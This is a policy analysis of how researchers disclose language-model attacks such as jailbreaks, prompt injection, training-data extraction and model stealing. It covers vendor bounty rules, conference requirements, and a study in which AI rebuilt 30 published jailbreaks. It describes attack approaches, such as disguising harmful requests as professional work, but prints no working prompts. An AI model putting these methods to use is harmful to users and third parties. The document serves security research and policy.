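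Disclosure can easily miss an affected developer. Wang and colleagues tested nine models from five developers and named four developers they had told. The fifth was Meta, whose Llama 3 model they had also broken. The team may not have mentioned Meta because it releases that model for download and could not have patched the copies people already had. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues did send early drafts to the makers of downloadable models, including Llama. Those developers could use the warning when they trained their next model.

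Owiredu-Ashley did not report the successful jailbreaks to anyone, judging that they revealed no new technical flaw. The jailbreaks disguised harmful requests as legitimate professional work, an approach that earlier papers had already documented.

This is partly reasonable, because vendors know that such tricks exist. But in ordinary software, a familiar type of bug is still worth reporting in a new product, because the vendor may not know the product has it. Owiredu-Ashley had tested recent models from three companies, and four of 15 conversations ended in a jailbreak. He ran only one conversation for each combination of task and model, so the vendors could have learned little from the results about how often their models failed. The prompts might have been more useful to them, and emailing the prompts would have taken very little time.

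### How long to wait when there is no patch

OpenAI could not have removed in 90 days what ChatGPT had memorised without a great deal of retraining, but it could block the particular prompt that the researchers planned to publish. An embargo on a language-model attack therefore gives the vendor time to mitigate the attack, and there is no strong reason to expect this to take the 90 days customary for a software patch. A filter might take a week, while a change to an interface that thousands of customers rely on might take more than three months.

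Some authors have instead made publication depend on whether the flaw has been fixed. Rivasseau writes that the unreleased code "will be safe to publish once it is useless". Waiting for a fix protects users better than a fixed date if vendors act quickly. If they don't, the code may stay private for years, and Rivasseau has no leverage over a company that never replied. Rivasseau would also have to test each new model to know whether the code still works, because vendors do not always announce fixes.

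Wang and colleagues told the vendors about the flaw on 21 January and described the disclosure process as ongoing when they submitted the paper. In their statement, they set no end date and did not say whether any vendor had confirmed the flaw, or what they would have done if one had asked for more time.

Delaying publication may serve no purpose when a model is already public. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), researchers recovered one person's full name, address and phone number from GPT-2, an OpenAI model that anyone could download. Nasr and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, later found the same problem in ChatGPT. The 2020 team told OpenAI about its findings, but its ethics statement mentions no waiting period. OpenAI could not have recalled GPT-2 in any case. Other companies training large models most needed the warning, and publication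 was the practical way to reach them.

That argument is weaker for the individual whose phone number the model had memorised. The researchers accepted that publishing would do some limited harm but judged that the benefits were greater. They also used only data that was already public, which limited what a reader could learn from the paper.

A reasonable approach would be to set a disclosure date, as Nasr and colleagues did, and move it earlier or later depending on what the vendor can do. A short extension does little harm if the vendor is a week away from a real improvement. But if the vendor says a fix is unlikely, a longer embargo mostly keeps its customers from learning about a risk they could reduce themselves, for example by keeping confidential data away from the model.

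### What authors leave out

The papers on attacks against OpenAI's models described their methods in full. If they left anything out, it was information that the attack had revealed, such as the widths of the GPT-3.5 models. Publishing the method but withholding such details makes sense when a vendor has already changed its service, because the method then works less well but the company's information is still confidential.

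Most of the 2026 preprints described attacks that might still work when the paper appeared. Their authors held back material that a reader could use immediately, but they often released something close to it.

Owiredu-Ashley withheld the attack prompts but announced the release of the system that generated them, including a language model trained to attack other models. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues withheld their database of successful prompts because they considered it a severe risk in the wrong hands, but they released the program that found those prompts, with its settings and instructions for running it.

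Wang and colleagues published their prompts with blanks in place of the harmful requests. The blanks keep offensive material out of the download and show good intentions, but they would not hinder anyone who wanted to misuse the prompts, because lists of harmful requests have been public for years. Wang and colleagues, Owiredu-Ashley, and the Mohammedalamen team all used one that Zou and colleagues had released in 2023.

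These authors have mostly withheld the finished product and published the means of making it. That stops people who would only copy and paste, and slows down people without money or equipment, since Owiredu-Ashley's attacking model ran on four expensive data-centre chips. Anyone with a budget and some patience could probably recreate what is missing. Rivasseau instead withheld the code and described the method, from which a capable programmer could recreate the code with a modest amount of work.

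There is good reason to release the tools, because other researchers need them to check the results and companies can use them to test their own models. A program that keeps finding new jailbreaks is more useful to both vendors and attackers than a list of old ones, which a vendor can block one by one.

Several authors restricted who can get the full material. Owiredu-Ashley offers it to researchers on request and will describe the two hidden test tasks to verified AI safety researchers. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues share their database only with affected vendors, and Wang and colleagues put the models' answers in an encrypted file for reviewers. Owiredu-Ashley must judge strangers' motives alone, without an institution's help. The other two arrangements are easier to run because the recipients are known in advance, but they prevent independent researchers from fully checking the results.

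Authors can also be careless when they describe what they left out. Mohammedalamen and colleagues state that they omitted successful jailbreak prompts from the paper, but they also refer readers to an example of a successful jailbreak in an appendix. The example may be harmless, since the team worked with small downloadable models. The inconsistency still suggests that authors should check the whole manuscript, including appendices, against the disclosure statement before submission.

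Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues write that if later evidence showed their work doing more harm than good, the ethical course would be to restrict further release or withhold sensitive details. They could do that with their code and database, but every version of their arXiv preprint would stay public, including an appendix that documents the instructions behind their attack program.

### Disclosures that leave no record

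Almost everything known about these disclosures comes from the people who made them. The papers don't include OpenAI's or Google's side, apart from OpenAI's confirmation of the stolen widths. Outside checks can complicate an account, as The Decoder's test on Microsoft's cloud did. A vendor might say that a report was too vague to act on, or that it was already working on a fix when the report arrived.

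The best-documented cases also come from an unusually well-connected group. Nicholas Carlini, Matthew Jagielski and Florian Tramèr worked on all three papers from 2023 and 2024 on ChatGPT, model stealing and poisoned datasets. Each team included people from Google DeepMind, and the model-stealing team had a member at OpenAI. These researchers could get permission for an experiment and find out privately whether it had worked. Rivasseau, working from a university, struggled to find out where to send a report. The difference may partly reflect the type of attack, because companies hear about many jailbreaks, while the theft of a model's parameters directly threatens their business.

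A few researchers have described the process in more detail than a disclosure statement allows. *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (2025), a paper on how to warn many parties at once, cites a 2022 example by Nicholas Boucher and Ross Anderson, who analysed their own disclosure in a separate paper. They had found that hidden characters could make program code look different from what a computer would run, a problem that affected products across the software industry. Most researchers who publish attacks deal with only a handful of vendors, so few have as much reason to write such an analysis.

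The five preprints from 2026 are not a random sample, so they cannot show how often authors notify vendors. A researcher could estimate the rate from a single month of cs.CR papers by finding every paper that attacks a named commercial product and recording whether the authors say they told the vendor, on what date, and with what result. Some authors notify the vendor but don't mention it in the paper, so the researcher would also need to email those whose papers don't say.

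Even that would miss researchers who reported a flaw and then decided not to publish, and only the vendors know how many there are. Vendors could fill much of this gap without revealing any attack by publishing how many model flaws were reported to them each year and how many they had fixed.

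## What companies and conferences ask of researchers

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for reporting policies at 264 AI vendors and found that 96 of them (36%) gave outside researchers no public way to report a flaw, not even a security contact. Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI risks in their policies. The largest vendors do more, and some have expanded their programmes since the study's data ended in August 2025, but they still treat most jailbreaks differently from ordinary software flaws.

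Leading security conferences also set rules for researchers who want to publish there. They ask how authors dealt with vendors, and some require authors to share their code.

### How the study worked

Piao and colleagues selected vendors from product lists published by Gartner, a market-research company. They chose nine categories, including generative models, coding assistants and data-science platforms, and counted each company once however many products it sold. Gartner's customers use the lists to decide what to buy, so well-known products dominate. The results may not hold for small firms that build on another company's model.

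For each vendor, the researchers checked the standard file in which websites publish security contacts, search engines, and three platforms that host bug bounties, which are programmes that pay people for reporting flaws. About 40% of the vendors ran a bug bounty, 16% had a reporting policy but paid nothing, and another 21 vendors offered only a contact address. Model providers did best, with only 8% lacking any reporting channel, compared with 68% of data-science platforms.

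The researchers then sorted the text of each policy into 15 standard elements, such as scope, rewards and legal terms. From the 48 policies that mentioned AI, they extracted 422 passages and labelled each by topic. Two researchers separately labelled the same 100 passages, and their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. One researcher labelled the rest. The team also compared archived copies of the policies and found 205 changes concerning AI between 2018 and August 2025.

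Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 320 incidents from a public database of AI failures, and with papers from the four leading security conferences, to see whether vendors were focusing on the right problems. (They give the number of papers as 260 in one place and 359 in another.) Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports about such content. The database relies heavily on news stories, though, and reporters are more likely to cover a chatbot's offensive answer than a flaw that a vendor quietly fixes.

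### Which flaws vendors accept

The table shows how many policies accepted or excluded some of the main types of flaw.

| Type of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without permission | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
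| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (invented answers) | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small because most vendors took no position on any given attack, but the pattern is clear enough. Vendors readily accept a flaw when the policy describes it by its result, such as a stranger reading a customer's files. They are less willing to accept one when the policy names a technique, such as a jailbreak, or a bad answer that harms nobody's account.

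A vendor that excludes prompt injection by name from the reports it accepts might still accept one as a data leak. For example, if a prompt injection causes an email assistant to send private messages to an attacker, the researcher can begin the report with the stolen messages.

Vendors that pay for AI flaws mostly price them like other flaws. Of the 33 bounties with public prices for AI flaws, 20 used the vendor's ordinary price list, nine paid more than for most ordinary flaws of similar severity, and four paid less.

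### How far policies lagged behind research

In 2016, Florian Tramèr and others published *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, which Piao and colleagues count as the first academic model extraction attack. Seven years later, in 2023, Google and Microsoft became the first vendors to name model extraction as a flaw that researchers could report.

The lag for prompt injection looks much shorter. Piao and colleagues measure it from an August 2019 preprint on words that change a language model's output when added to the input. The first vendor to list prompt injection was Asana, a project management software company. The study dates the listing to March 2020 in one passage and June 2020 in another, so the lag was seven or ten months.

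Both dates are hard to believe, because the term "prompt injection" only came into use in September 2022. If Asana added its note after that, the lag was at least three years. That is probably still shorter than the lag for model extraction. Vendors reacted quickly once ChatGPT had made the problem familiar. Seven companies changed their AI rules in 2023, and at least twenty did in 2024.

One likely reason is that vendors could hear about prompt injection without reading research papers. After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, people widely discussed prompt injection and jailbreaks on social media, and anybody with a chatbot could try them. Model extraction took more skill, and a customer would not notice it. The starting points also differ, because the 2016 paper described the attack that vendors later listed, while the 2019 preprint described only a related one.

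Both lags end when vendors first named an attack, though some may have accepted reports of it earlier. Piao and colleagues class 115 vendors as silent because they take reports but have not updated their policies for AI. One of them, the coding assistant company Cursor, doesn't mention AI flaws in its policy but has patched one that let an attacker use prompt injection to run programs on a user's computer.

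Another 49 of the silent vendors use outside platforms whose reporting forms now include categories for language-model flaws. Researchers who select one of these categories won't know in advance whether the vendor will consider the report, but a serious attack is still worth submitting.

### Why vendors turn jailbreaks away

Vendors gave several reasons for excluding AI flaws. Eight said the flaw had no clear effect on security, seven said the model was behaving as expected, and five said nobody could reliably reproduce the results. Google said that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be impossible. OpenAI said that problems with a model are not separate flaws it can fix directly.

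The argument that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session works well when someone tricks a chatbot into swearing, but it is weak when the chatbot explains how to make a weapon, because that puts people outside the conversation at risk.

The lack of a single fix is a better reason for not paying. A bounty normally pays for a report of one flaw, which the vendor then fixes. If a vendor can block a particular prompt but not fix the weakness behind it, researchers could keep selling the vendor new versions of the prompt. But this doesn't explain why a vendor would refuse to read an unpaid report, which could still help it improve its filters or train its next model.

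Researchers can object that such exclusions leave publication as the only channel. This is true of the 96 vendors with no contact, and nearly true of any vendor that rejects AI reports and offers no alternative. It is less true of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which all accept jailbreak reports outside their main bounties. But those reports usually earn no money and may get no reply, while a preprint gives its authors a public, dated claim to the discovery. A researcher who expects to be ignored has little reason to wait 90 days before posting.

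### The largest vendors in late 2026

OpenAI has changed its policy the most since the study. In March, it opened a public bounty for safety problems that do not count as ordinary security flaws (OpenAI, 2026). The bounty covers prompt injection that takes over another person's AI agent (a program that can browse or act for its user) and makes it leak information or do something harmful. It still excludes general jailbreaks, but OpenAI will consider other flaws that lead directly to harm if it can take a specific step to fix them.

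OpenAI requires an attack to work at least half the time. This spares its staff from investigating flukes, but the threshold is high for an attack that someone can easily repeat. A malicious web page that hijacked one in three visiting agents would not qualify, yet it could harm thousands of people.

OpenAI pays for some jailbreaks in private. In July, it doubled its reward to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works across many harmful questions, in tests about biological risks (OpenAI, 2026). Pogorelec (2026) reported in November that OpenAI's separate bounty for security flaws now pays up to $172,000 with bonuses. Ticong (2026) reported that OpenAI also plans an AI-assisted security sprint with outside researchers.

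Anthropic also has two programmes. The public one covers infrastructure and code, under Anthropic's May 2026 policy on the bounty platform HackerOne. The other, the *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that reveals detailed information about biological threats. Researchers have to apply, and those accepted can test the current model and its filters for free.

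Google started a dedicated AI bug bounty programme in October 2025, announced in *How we’re securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025). According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the programme excludes jailbreaks and prompt injection as such, but includes attacks that change a victim's account, leak sensitive data or copy a model's parameters. Google therefore judges an attack mainly by its result. It asks users to report bad answers through the product, so its staff can see which model and conversation were involved.

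| Programme | Main flaws covered | Top reward | Condition on publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, safety bounty | Prompt injection against other people's agents | – | – |
| OpenAI, biology bounty | Universal jailbreaks | $50,000 | Non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic, public bounty | Infrastructure and code | – | Written confirmation first |
| Anthropic, model safety bounty | Universal jailbreaks on biological threats | $35,000 | Non-disclosure agreement |
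| Google, AI bounty | Account changes, data leaks, stolen parameters | $20,000 | – |

Researchers who accept money for a jailbreak may have to forgo publishing it. Under Anthropic's agreement, they cannot describe a jailbreak outside the programme without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it. This is understandable for biological threats, since a small change might make an old jailbreak work again. But a doctoral student who needs publications might reasonably prefer to report the jailbreak by email, forgo the $35,000 and publish the work.

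The public programme is more open, but its terms are also awkward. Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing. But it also tells them not to reveal a flaw, or that one exists, until they have written confirmation. Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports within three working days but sets no deadline for that confirmation. A researcher who heard nothing for 90 days and then published, as is common in software, would break the rule and could lose the legal protection that depends on following it.

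It can also be hard to tell where to send a jailbreak. The May 2026 policy gives one email address, and Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, gives another. Rivasseau seems to have used the one in the older policy. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page also has a form, but only for universal jailbreaks on biological threats.

Bounty programs have also struggled with AI-written reports. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google stopped accepting product reports in its open-source bounty in October 2026 because invalid ones had overwhelmed its reviewers. GitHub had split its bounty into public and private programs after a similar surge, according to *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026).

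Anthropic now requires a working demonstration with every report to its public bounty. This filters out speculative reports, but a researcher has to build a usable attack before the company will look at the problem.

### What conferences require

The four leading security conferences agree that authors should limit harm, but they differ on what authors must do and when. The table gives the rules for the 2027 meetings, except for CCS, whose rules are for 2026.

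| Conference | Telling the vendor | Ethics statement | Code and data |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy | By the rebuttal deadline, with rare exceptions | Required | Sharing strongly encouraged |
| USENIX Security | No deadline in the call for papers | Recommended | Authors must share or explain why not |
| CCS | No deadline in the call for papers | Required if the work raises concerns | Authors must share or explain why not |
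| NDSS | Authors should report serious flaws or discuss a plan | Optional | Sharing strongly encouraged |

The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy prefers authors to disclose vulnerabilities to vendors before submitting a paper, and asks those who haven't for a detailed plan. Reviewers can reject a paper for lack of disclosure. But only papers that survive the first round of review get a rebuttal, in which authors answer reviewers' questions, so a team whose paper is rejected early may never reach the rebuttal deadline.

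The NDSS Symposium gives authors more discretion. It says they should report a "potentially high-impact vulnerability" or at least discuss how they plan to, and its organisers can reject a paper that does not deal adequately with ethical concerns. ACM CCS's *Call for Papers* requires an ethics section for work on real-world flaws and gives responsible disclosure as an example of how to reduce harm.

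*Reflection, Education, Consistency*, by Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, reports that USENIX made ethics statements compulsory in 2025 and rejected over 20% of papers in the first round, mainly for missing statements. USENIX kept the requirement the following year, when IEEE's *USENIX Security 2026* notice warned that organisers could reject a paper without review over a missing or inadequate statement. For 2027, USENIX only recommends an ethics appendix, though reviewers will still assess the ethics of every paper.

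Hantke and colleagues studied 99 calls for papers and interviewed 20 security researchers, including some who had chaired conference committees. Interviewees complained that the rules were complicated, differed between conferences and changed from year to year. Several warned that too much regulation would lead people to have a language model write the ethics section instead of thinking about it. That seems a fair worry about a required written section, though a deadline for telling the vendor is harder to satisfy with text alone.

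Machine-learning conferences have tended to ask for general statements. In 2025, NeurIPS authors filled in a checklist with questions about code and about safeguards for releasing models with a high risk of misuse. ICLR has encouraged authors to add statements on ethics and reproducibility. Neither the checklist nor the statements set a deadline for telling a vendor about a flaw.

Security conferences turn away many papers about AI models. NDSS may reject work whose main contribution is to AI, and ACM CCS considers collections of examples or trial-and-error attacks out of scope. A team that has only found a set of prompts that work against a popular chatbot is therefore more likely to submit to a machine-learning conference or leave the paper on arXiv.

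### Sharing code without spreading an attack

A rule that makes authors share an attack's code can conflict with their duty to limit harm, because attackers can use the code as easily as the researchers who want to check it.

Under USENIX's 2026 rules, failure to share research materials publicly and permanently would mean immediate rejection, even for a conditionally accepted paper, according to secartifacts' *Ethics and open science policy*. USENIX's own call for artifacts (code, data and similar materials) allowed exceptions for ethical reasons, such as for attacks on unpatched flaws, but authors still had to release everything else.

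The newer rules make this exception clearer. For 2027, USENIX accepts "adversarial risk" as a reason to keep materials private. ACM CCS accepts concerns about disclosure or about releasing an attack too soon, and suggests giving reviewers a partial or censored version. Reviewers may reject a paper if they find the explanation unconvincing and cannot judge the paper without the missing code.

Both conferences also let authors give reviewers the full code in confidence and say which parts they will never release. This is a sensible compromise because someone other than the authors can then test the attack. It would suit a researcher like Rivasseau, who withheld the code for a preprint.

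Sharing code with reviewers carries some risk. USENIX wants the code on an anonymous website that doesn't track visitors, and the files must stay there throughout the review. The second round for 2027 lasts 109 days, from 29 January to 18 May. If the link leaked, the authors would have no record of who had opened it. CCS lets authors give reviewers login details as well as links, which is safer when the code is a working attack.

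Authors also have to decide what "the rest" of their materials includes. Some of the 2026 preprints withheld successful jailbreaks but released the program that generated them. The conferences leave these choices to authors and reviewers.

### Rules that arrive after the preprint

A conference can refuse to publish a paper but has no power to remove it from arXiv. The IEEE symposium, USENIX and the NDSS Symposium all let authors post preprints during review, though NDSS discourages it.

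A team could submit an attack on a chatbot to the IEEE symposium and post it on arXiv the same day. The team could tell the vendor weeks later and still meet the rebuttal deadline, though by then anyone could have read the attack. Reviewers might reject the paper for putting users at risk, and that possibility may persuade a careful team to contact the vendor first. If a team posts the attack anyway, a rejection comes too late to protect users.

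Sharing rules can also take effect after the preprint is out. If a team submits to USENIX and posts a preprint without code, it doesn't have to publish the code until the conference accepts the paper, and then only what it can safely release. In the second round for 2027, arXiv readers could therefore have the paper's claims for 100 days without the code needed to check them.

Authors who need more time can ask USENIX not to publish a paper accepted in the first round until the symposium opens on 11 August, 209 days after final papers are due. This could give a vendor months to prepare a fix, but only if the authors also keep the paper off arXiv.

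Neither the IEEE symposium nor NDSS lets authors withdraw a paper from review once they have received their reviews. If a vendor asks for more time after that, the authors have to raise the request with the organisers.

Many preprints never come under these rules. Barbieri and colleagues found that only a small share of security preprints reach the four conferences, and nobody knows how many of the others were reviewed there and rejected. An independent researcher who doesn't plan to submit anywhere can ignore all four calls for papers.

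### Shared reporting and legal protection

An attack that works on several companies' models currently needs several reports. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic tells researchers to contact each affected company separately. A team with a jailbreak that works on four models may therefore have to find four addresses, follow four sets of rules and agree on a publication date with four companies.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and others, 2025) proposes a common system for reporting flaws. Researchers would describe flaws in a standard format, and companies would run disclosure programmes with a broad scope and legal protection for those who report in good faith. Shared infrastructure would pass each report to every company the flaw might affect. This would help most with jailbreaks that work on several companies' models, which existing bounties handle poorly.

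Attackers would want access to a central store of unfixed attacks, so a common system would have to control who can read what. The system would also attract the kind of AI-written reports that have swamped Google and GitHub. A standard form could at least include fields for how many times the researcher tried the attack and how often it worked, which would make weak reports easier to spot.

Piao and colleagues suggest some easier steps. Vendors with no reporting channel should publish an email address. Companies that build products on someone else's model should either forward reports to its developer or tell researchers which model they use. Otherwise, a researcher who finds a flaw in a shopping assistant may report it to a retailer that cannot fix it, and never learn who developed the model.

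*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Sven Cattell and others, 2024) proposes extending disclosure programmes to problems that are not security flaws, such as bias, and having an independent panel settle disputes. The panel would address a weakness of current programmes, in which the vendor alone decides whether a report counts. Vendors might be reluctant to accept its rulings if they had to pay for each flaw it recognised.

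Most vendors don't offer researchers a safe harbour, which is a promise not to take legal action against those who follow the vendor's rules. Piao and colleagues found one in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and 18% of the rest, which works out at about 54 of the 264 vendors, or a fifth.

Companies' promises not to take legal action against good-faith researchers often have limits. Anthropic, for instance, decides whether a researcher acted in good faith. Its public bounty also excludes jailbreaks, so it is unclear whether the promise protects people who test for them. A company's promise also cannot bind prosecutors or other companies whose systems the researcher accessed.

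Companies can also stop research without going to court, by closing the researcher's account. Researchers run this risk because testing a model's safety rules usually means breaking its terms of use. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and others asked companies to protect good-faith safety researchers from suspension as well as from lawsuits. Companies would need some way to tell these researchers from people who merely claim to be doing research.

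Researchers could register projects in advance with a shared reporting system, which could also issue dated receipts for reports. Conference reviewers now mostly have to take authors' word that they told a vendor, and these records would give reviewers something to check.

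## From published paper to working attack

Several of the 2026 preprints explained an attack but withheld its code or prompts. Withholding them protects users only if rebuilding the missing part takes skill or time, and jailbreaks can now be rebuilt quickly. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used AI to turn 30 published jailbreaks into working test programs, in an average of 28.2 minutes each. Evidence of real attackers doing the same is much harder to find. Google's investigators and a large study of criminal forums both describe people who rely on simple tricks and ready-made tools.

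### Thirty jailbreaks rebuilt

Papers on jailbreaks test different models and score the answers in different ways, so readers cannot easily compare their success rates. Shared test suites help, but engineers have had to add each new attack by hand, often weeks or months after publication. *Jailbreak Foundry* describes a system that Fang and colleagues built to speed this up. ICML's plain-language summary of the paper lists authorised safety testing among the system's uses.

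On average, the rebuilt attacks succeeded about as often as the originals. The average difference was only 0.26 percentage points because results above and below the published rates cancelled out. The average absolute difference was 5.7 points. One attack did 16 points worse than its paper had reported, and another did 20 points better.

The system could consult the original authors' released code for 22 of the attacks, but had only the text of the paper for the other eight. Fang and colleagues also rebuilt five attacks that had code twice each, once with the code and once without it. In the table, the success rate is the share of harmful requests that the model answered, and the first two rows are averages of the paper's individual results.

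| Attacks | Material used | Success rate in the original papers | Success rate when rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 with released code | Paper and code | 81.8% | 83.8% |
| 8 without usable code | Paper only | 90.0% | 85.6% |
| 5 chosen for a separate test | Paper and code | 77.0% | 86.3% |
| The same 5 | Paper only | 77.0% | 66.5% |

The eight attacks without code scored, on average, about four and a half points below their papers' results. Two did slightly better than reported, and the worst fell 11.8 points short. They needed about four rounds of work on average, compared with three for the others, so the missing code probably added minutes rather than days. The comparison is rough for three of the eight because people scored the original results, while Fang and colleagues used an AI model to score theirs.

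The test on five attacks suggests that code matters more than this. Having the code raised the average success rate by about 20 points. The gains ranged from about five points for two of the attacks to 49 for another, and Fang and colleagues found that code helped most with complicated attacks. The average may exaggerate the usual benefit, because they chose the five partly for how far the rebuilt versions had beaten the published results. Authors who release code can also leave details out of the text. Those who release only a paper may describe the method more fully, which would help explain why the eight lost so little.

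Withholding code therefore seems to make complicated attacks harder to copy, more so than simple ones. Even so, the weakest of the five text-only versions worked about half the time. That would be a poor result for a researcher trying to confirm a published figure, but it may be good enough for an attacker who can try again.

### Limits of the laboratory result

Fang and colleagues considered only papers that used one of two standard collections of harmful requests, so their 30 attacks do not show how often AI could rebuild a paper picked at random. A broader exercise had less success. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* describes a challenge in which volunteers used AI coding agents to check the main claims of the conference's papers. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers in 19 days. They verified at least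 one claim in 51% of the papers but fully reproduced only 266, or 12%.

Jailbreaks are probably easier to reproduce than most machine-learning research. Many consist of a short program and some text, and anyone with access to a model can try them. Reproducing other papers may require weeks of training on expensive chips.

*Jailbreak Foundry* was also built by specialists, and the 28.2 minutes do not include the time they spent building it. But they have released its code, so others would not have to start from nothing. They acknowledge that it could make misuse easier and call for responsible release.

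The original papers had mostly tested older models, and the rebuilt attacks were less effective on a newer one. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.1, the 30 attacks succeeded 29.5% of the time on average, and six never worked. But one attack succeeded 94% of the time, and an attacker needs only one that works. Rebuilding all 30 to find it would take about 14 hours at the average speed.

A high success rate does not mean that the answers would help a criminal, because a model can break its rules and still give vague or wrong advice. In most of the tests, another AI model decided whether an answer counted as harmful, and nobody tried to act on the answers.

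### What attackers did before ChatGPT

The best-known comparison between academic attacks and real ones is *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022). Academic researchers typically compute gradients to make adversarial examples. The team included people from Meta and the security company Norton, and its evidence predates the release of ChatGPT.

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, held more than 1,600 reports in August 2022. A search for "evasion" found two, and a search for "adversarial machine learning" found six. These searches could have missed relevant cases because journalists and victims may not use researchers' terms.

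The team then looked at a security company's system for detecting phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022, the system gave uncertain results for 9,174 pages that imitated the 40 most commonly copied sites. Two of the researchers looked through about 4,600 of these and stopped when they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples. The creators of these 100 pages seemed to have used simple methods, such as altering or leaving out a company's name or logo.

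Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they cannot be certain, because only the attacker knows how a page was made. Their sample also contained only pages that the system could not classify confidently. It would have excluded any page that the system confidently misclassified, and a sophisticated attack might produce such a page.

Their evidence from a 2021 contest shows more directly how skilled people choose a method. Contestants had 42 days to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors, and the organisers ranked them by how many attempts succeeded and how few queries they sent. Four teams got every page past every detector. The winners, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, had planned to start by copying the detectors, an academic technique called model extraction. When they saw how few queries the leading team had used, they decided that copying would take too many and relied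 on their knowledge of web pages instead.

Query counts were also a poor measure of effort. The winners used 320 queries but did not finish until the last day, partly because they were waiting to see what others did. The person who came third used 608 and finished by day 12. An attack that looks efficient in a paper may therefore take more of a criminal's time than a cruder one.

Real systems can also defeat an attack that works on an isolated model. Facebook's spam defences had four layers, which looked for automated activity, fake or stolen accounts, suspicious behaviour and, finally, forbidden content. Spammers whose posts were blocked usually could not tell which layer had caught them. Many academic attacks instead assume the attacker can query one model as often as necessary and see every answer.

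Apruzzese and colleagues then reviewed all 88 papers on attacking or defending machine-learning models that the four leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 63% experimented on images, only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusions, and 20% included tests on real systems. Most criminals would have had little use for such research, even if they understood it well.

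Chatbots have narrowed this gap. Four of the five 2026 jailbreak preprints discussed earlier tested commercial models that anyone can use, and jailbreaks are written in ordinary language. In July 2022, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, said the expensive part for a criminal was "the engineering part of building a tool" that could produce many different attacks, not calculating an adversarial example. *Jailbreak Foundry* automates some engineering of that kind, so the economic argument from 2022 may be weaker now.

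### Looking for papers behind recent attacks

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) draws on Google's investigations of break-ins and its records of how people misuse its Gemini models. It describes many attacks by criminals and state-backed hackers but traces none of them to an academic paper.

Hackers who wanted Gemini to break its rules often told it a false story, such as that they were security experts. Owiredu-Ashley's jailbreaks used a similar disguise, but that doesn't show the hackers had read any papers about it, since pretending to be an expert is an obvious thing to try. Jailbreaks will be hard to trace to their sources because the simplest ones are the most widely used, and many people could have thought of them independently.

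Attackers who targeted AI systems in early 2026 mostly used methods that long predate chatbots, such as hiding malicious code in popular software libraries. Google Threat Intelligence Group concluded that they had not achieved "breakthrough capabilities" against the core security of the leading models. Google sells one of those models, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but it also has evidence that outsiders lack.

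The same investigators did find hackers using other kinds of published security research. Some experimented with a public collection of more than 85,000 software flaws, which a Chinese bug-bounty platform gathered between 2010 and 2016, to make an AI model better at finding new ones. A group known as APT45 sent thousands of prompts to analyse publicly known flaws and check demonstrations of how to exploit them. These flaws were in ordinary software, but the work is close to what *Jailbreak Foundry* does. The group used AI to turn published material into working attacks on a scale that Google thought would otherwise be impractical.

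Researchers can study less sophisticated attackers through criminal forums. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), Hughes, Collier and Thomas analysed 97,895 discussions that began between November 2022 and December 2025 and contained AI-related words. They used software to sort the discussions by topic, and read more than 3,000 of them closely.

One paper on criminal forums calls laboratory studies of jailbreaks a "poor guide" to what criminals adopt. Experienced researchers with good equipment can do things that most forum members cannot, and an attack that works may still not make money. Members often asked for and shared jailbreaks, but from late 2024 they complained that working ones were hard to find and usually lasted only a few days or a week. Many turned to models they could download, which do not change but are generally less capable.

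Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that beginners succeeded in making criminal tools with jailbroken models. The developers of one chatbot sold for criminal use admitted that it was just an unrestricted chatbot and that anyone could get similar results with a well-known jailbreak. Most people who wanted to commit technical crimes still used ready-made scripts.

If jailbreaks last only a few days, someone who needs a month to turn a paper into a program may find that the vendor has already blocked the attack, while someone who needs half an hour could use it on the day the preprint appears. The forum study gives no sign that members were working this way, but most of its evidence predates *Jailbreak Foundry*.

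Published research may also reach criminals indirectly. Hughes and colleagues say that new kinds of attack rarely if ever come from the criminal underground, and that academics, security companies and governments develop most of them. A programmer could build a tool from a paper and sell it to people who have never heard of the paper. In February 2026, Google described a service called Xanthorox that was advertised as having its own model but ran on jailbroken commercial ones. Its customers would not need to know which jailbreak it used or who had discovered it.

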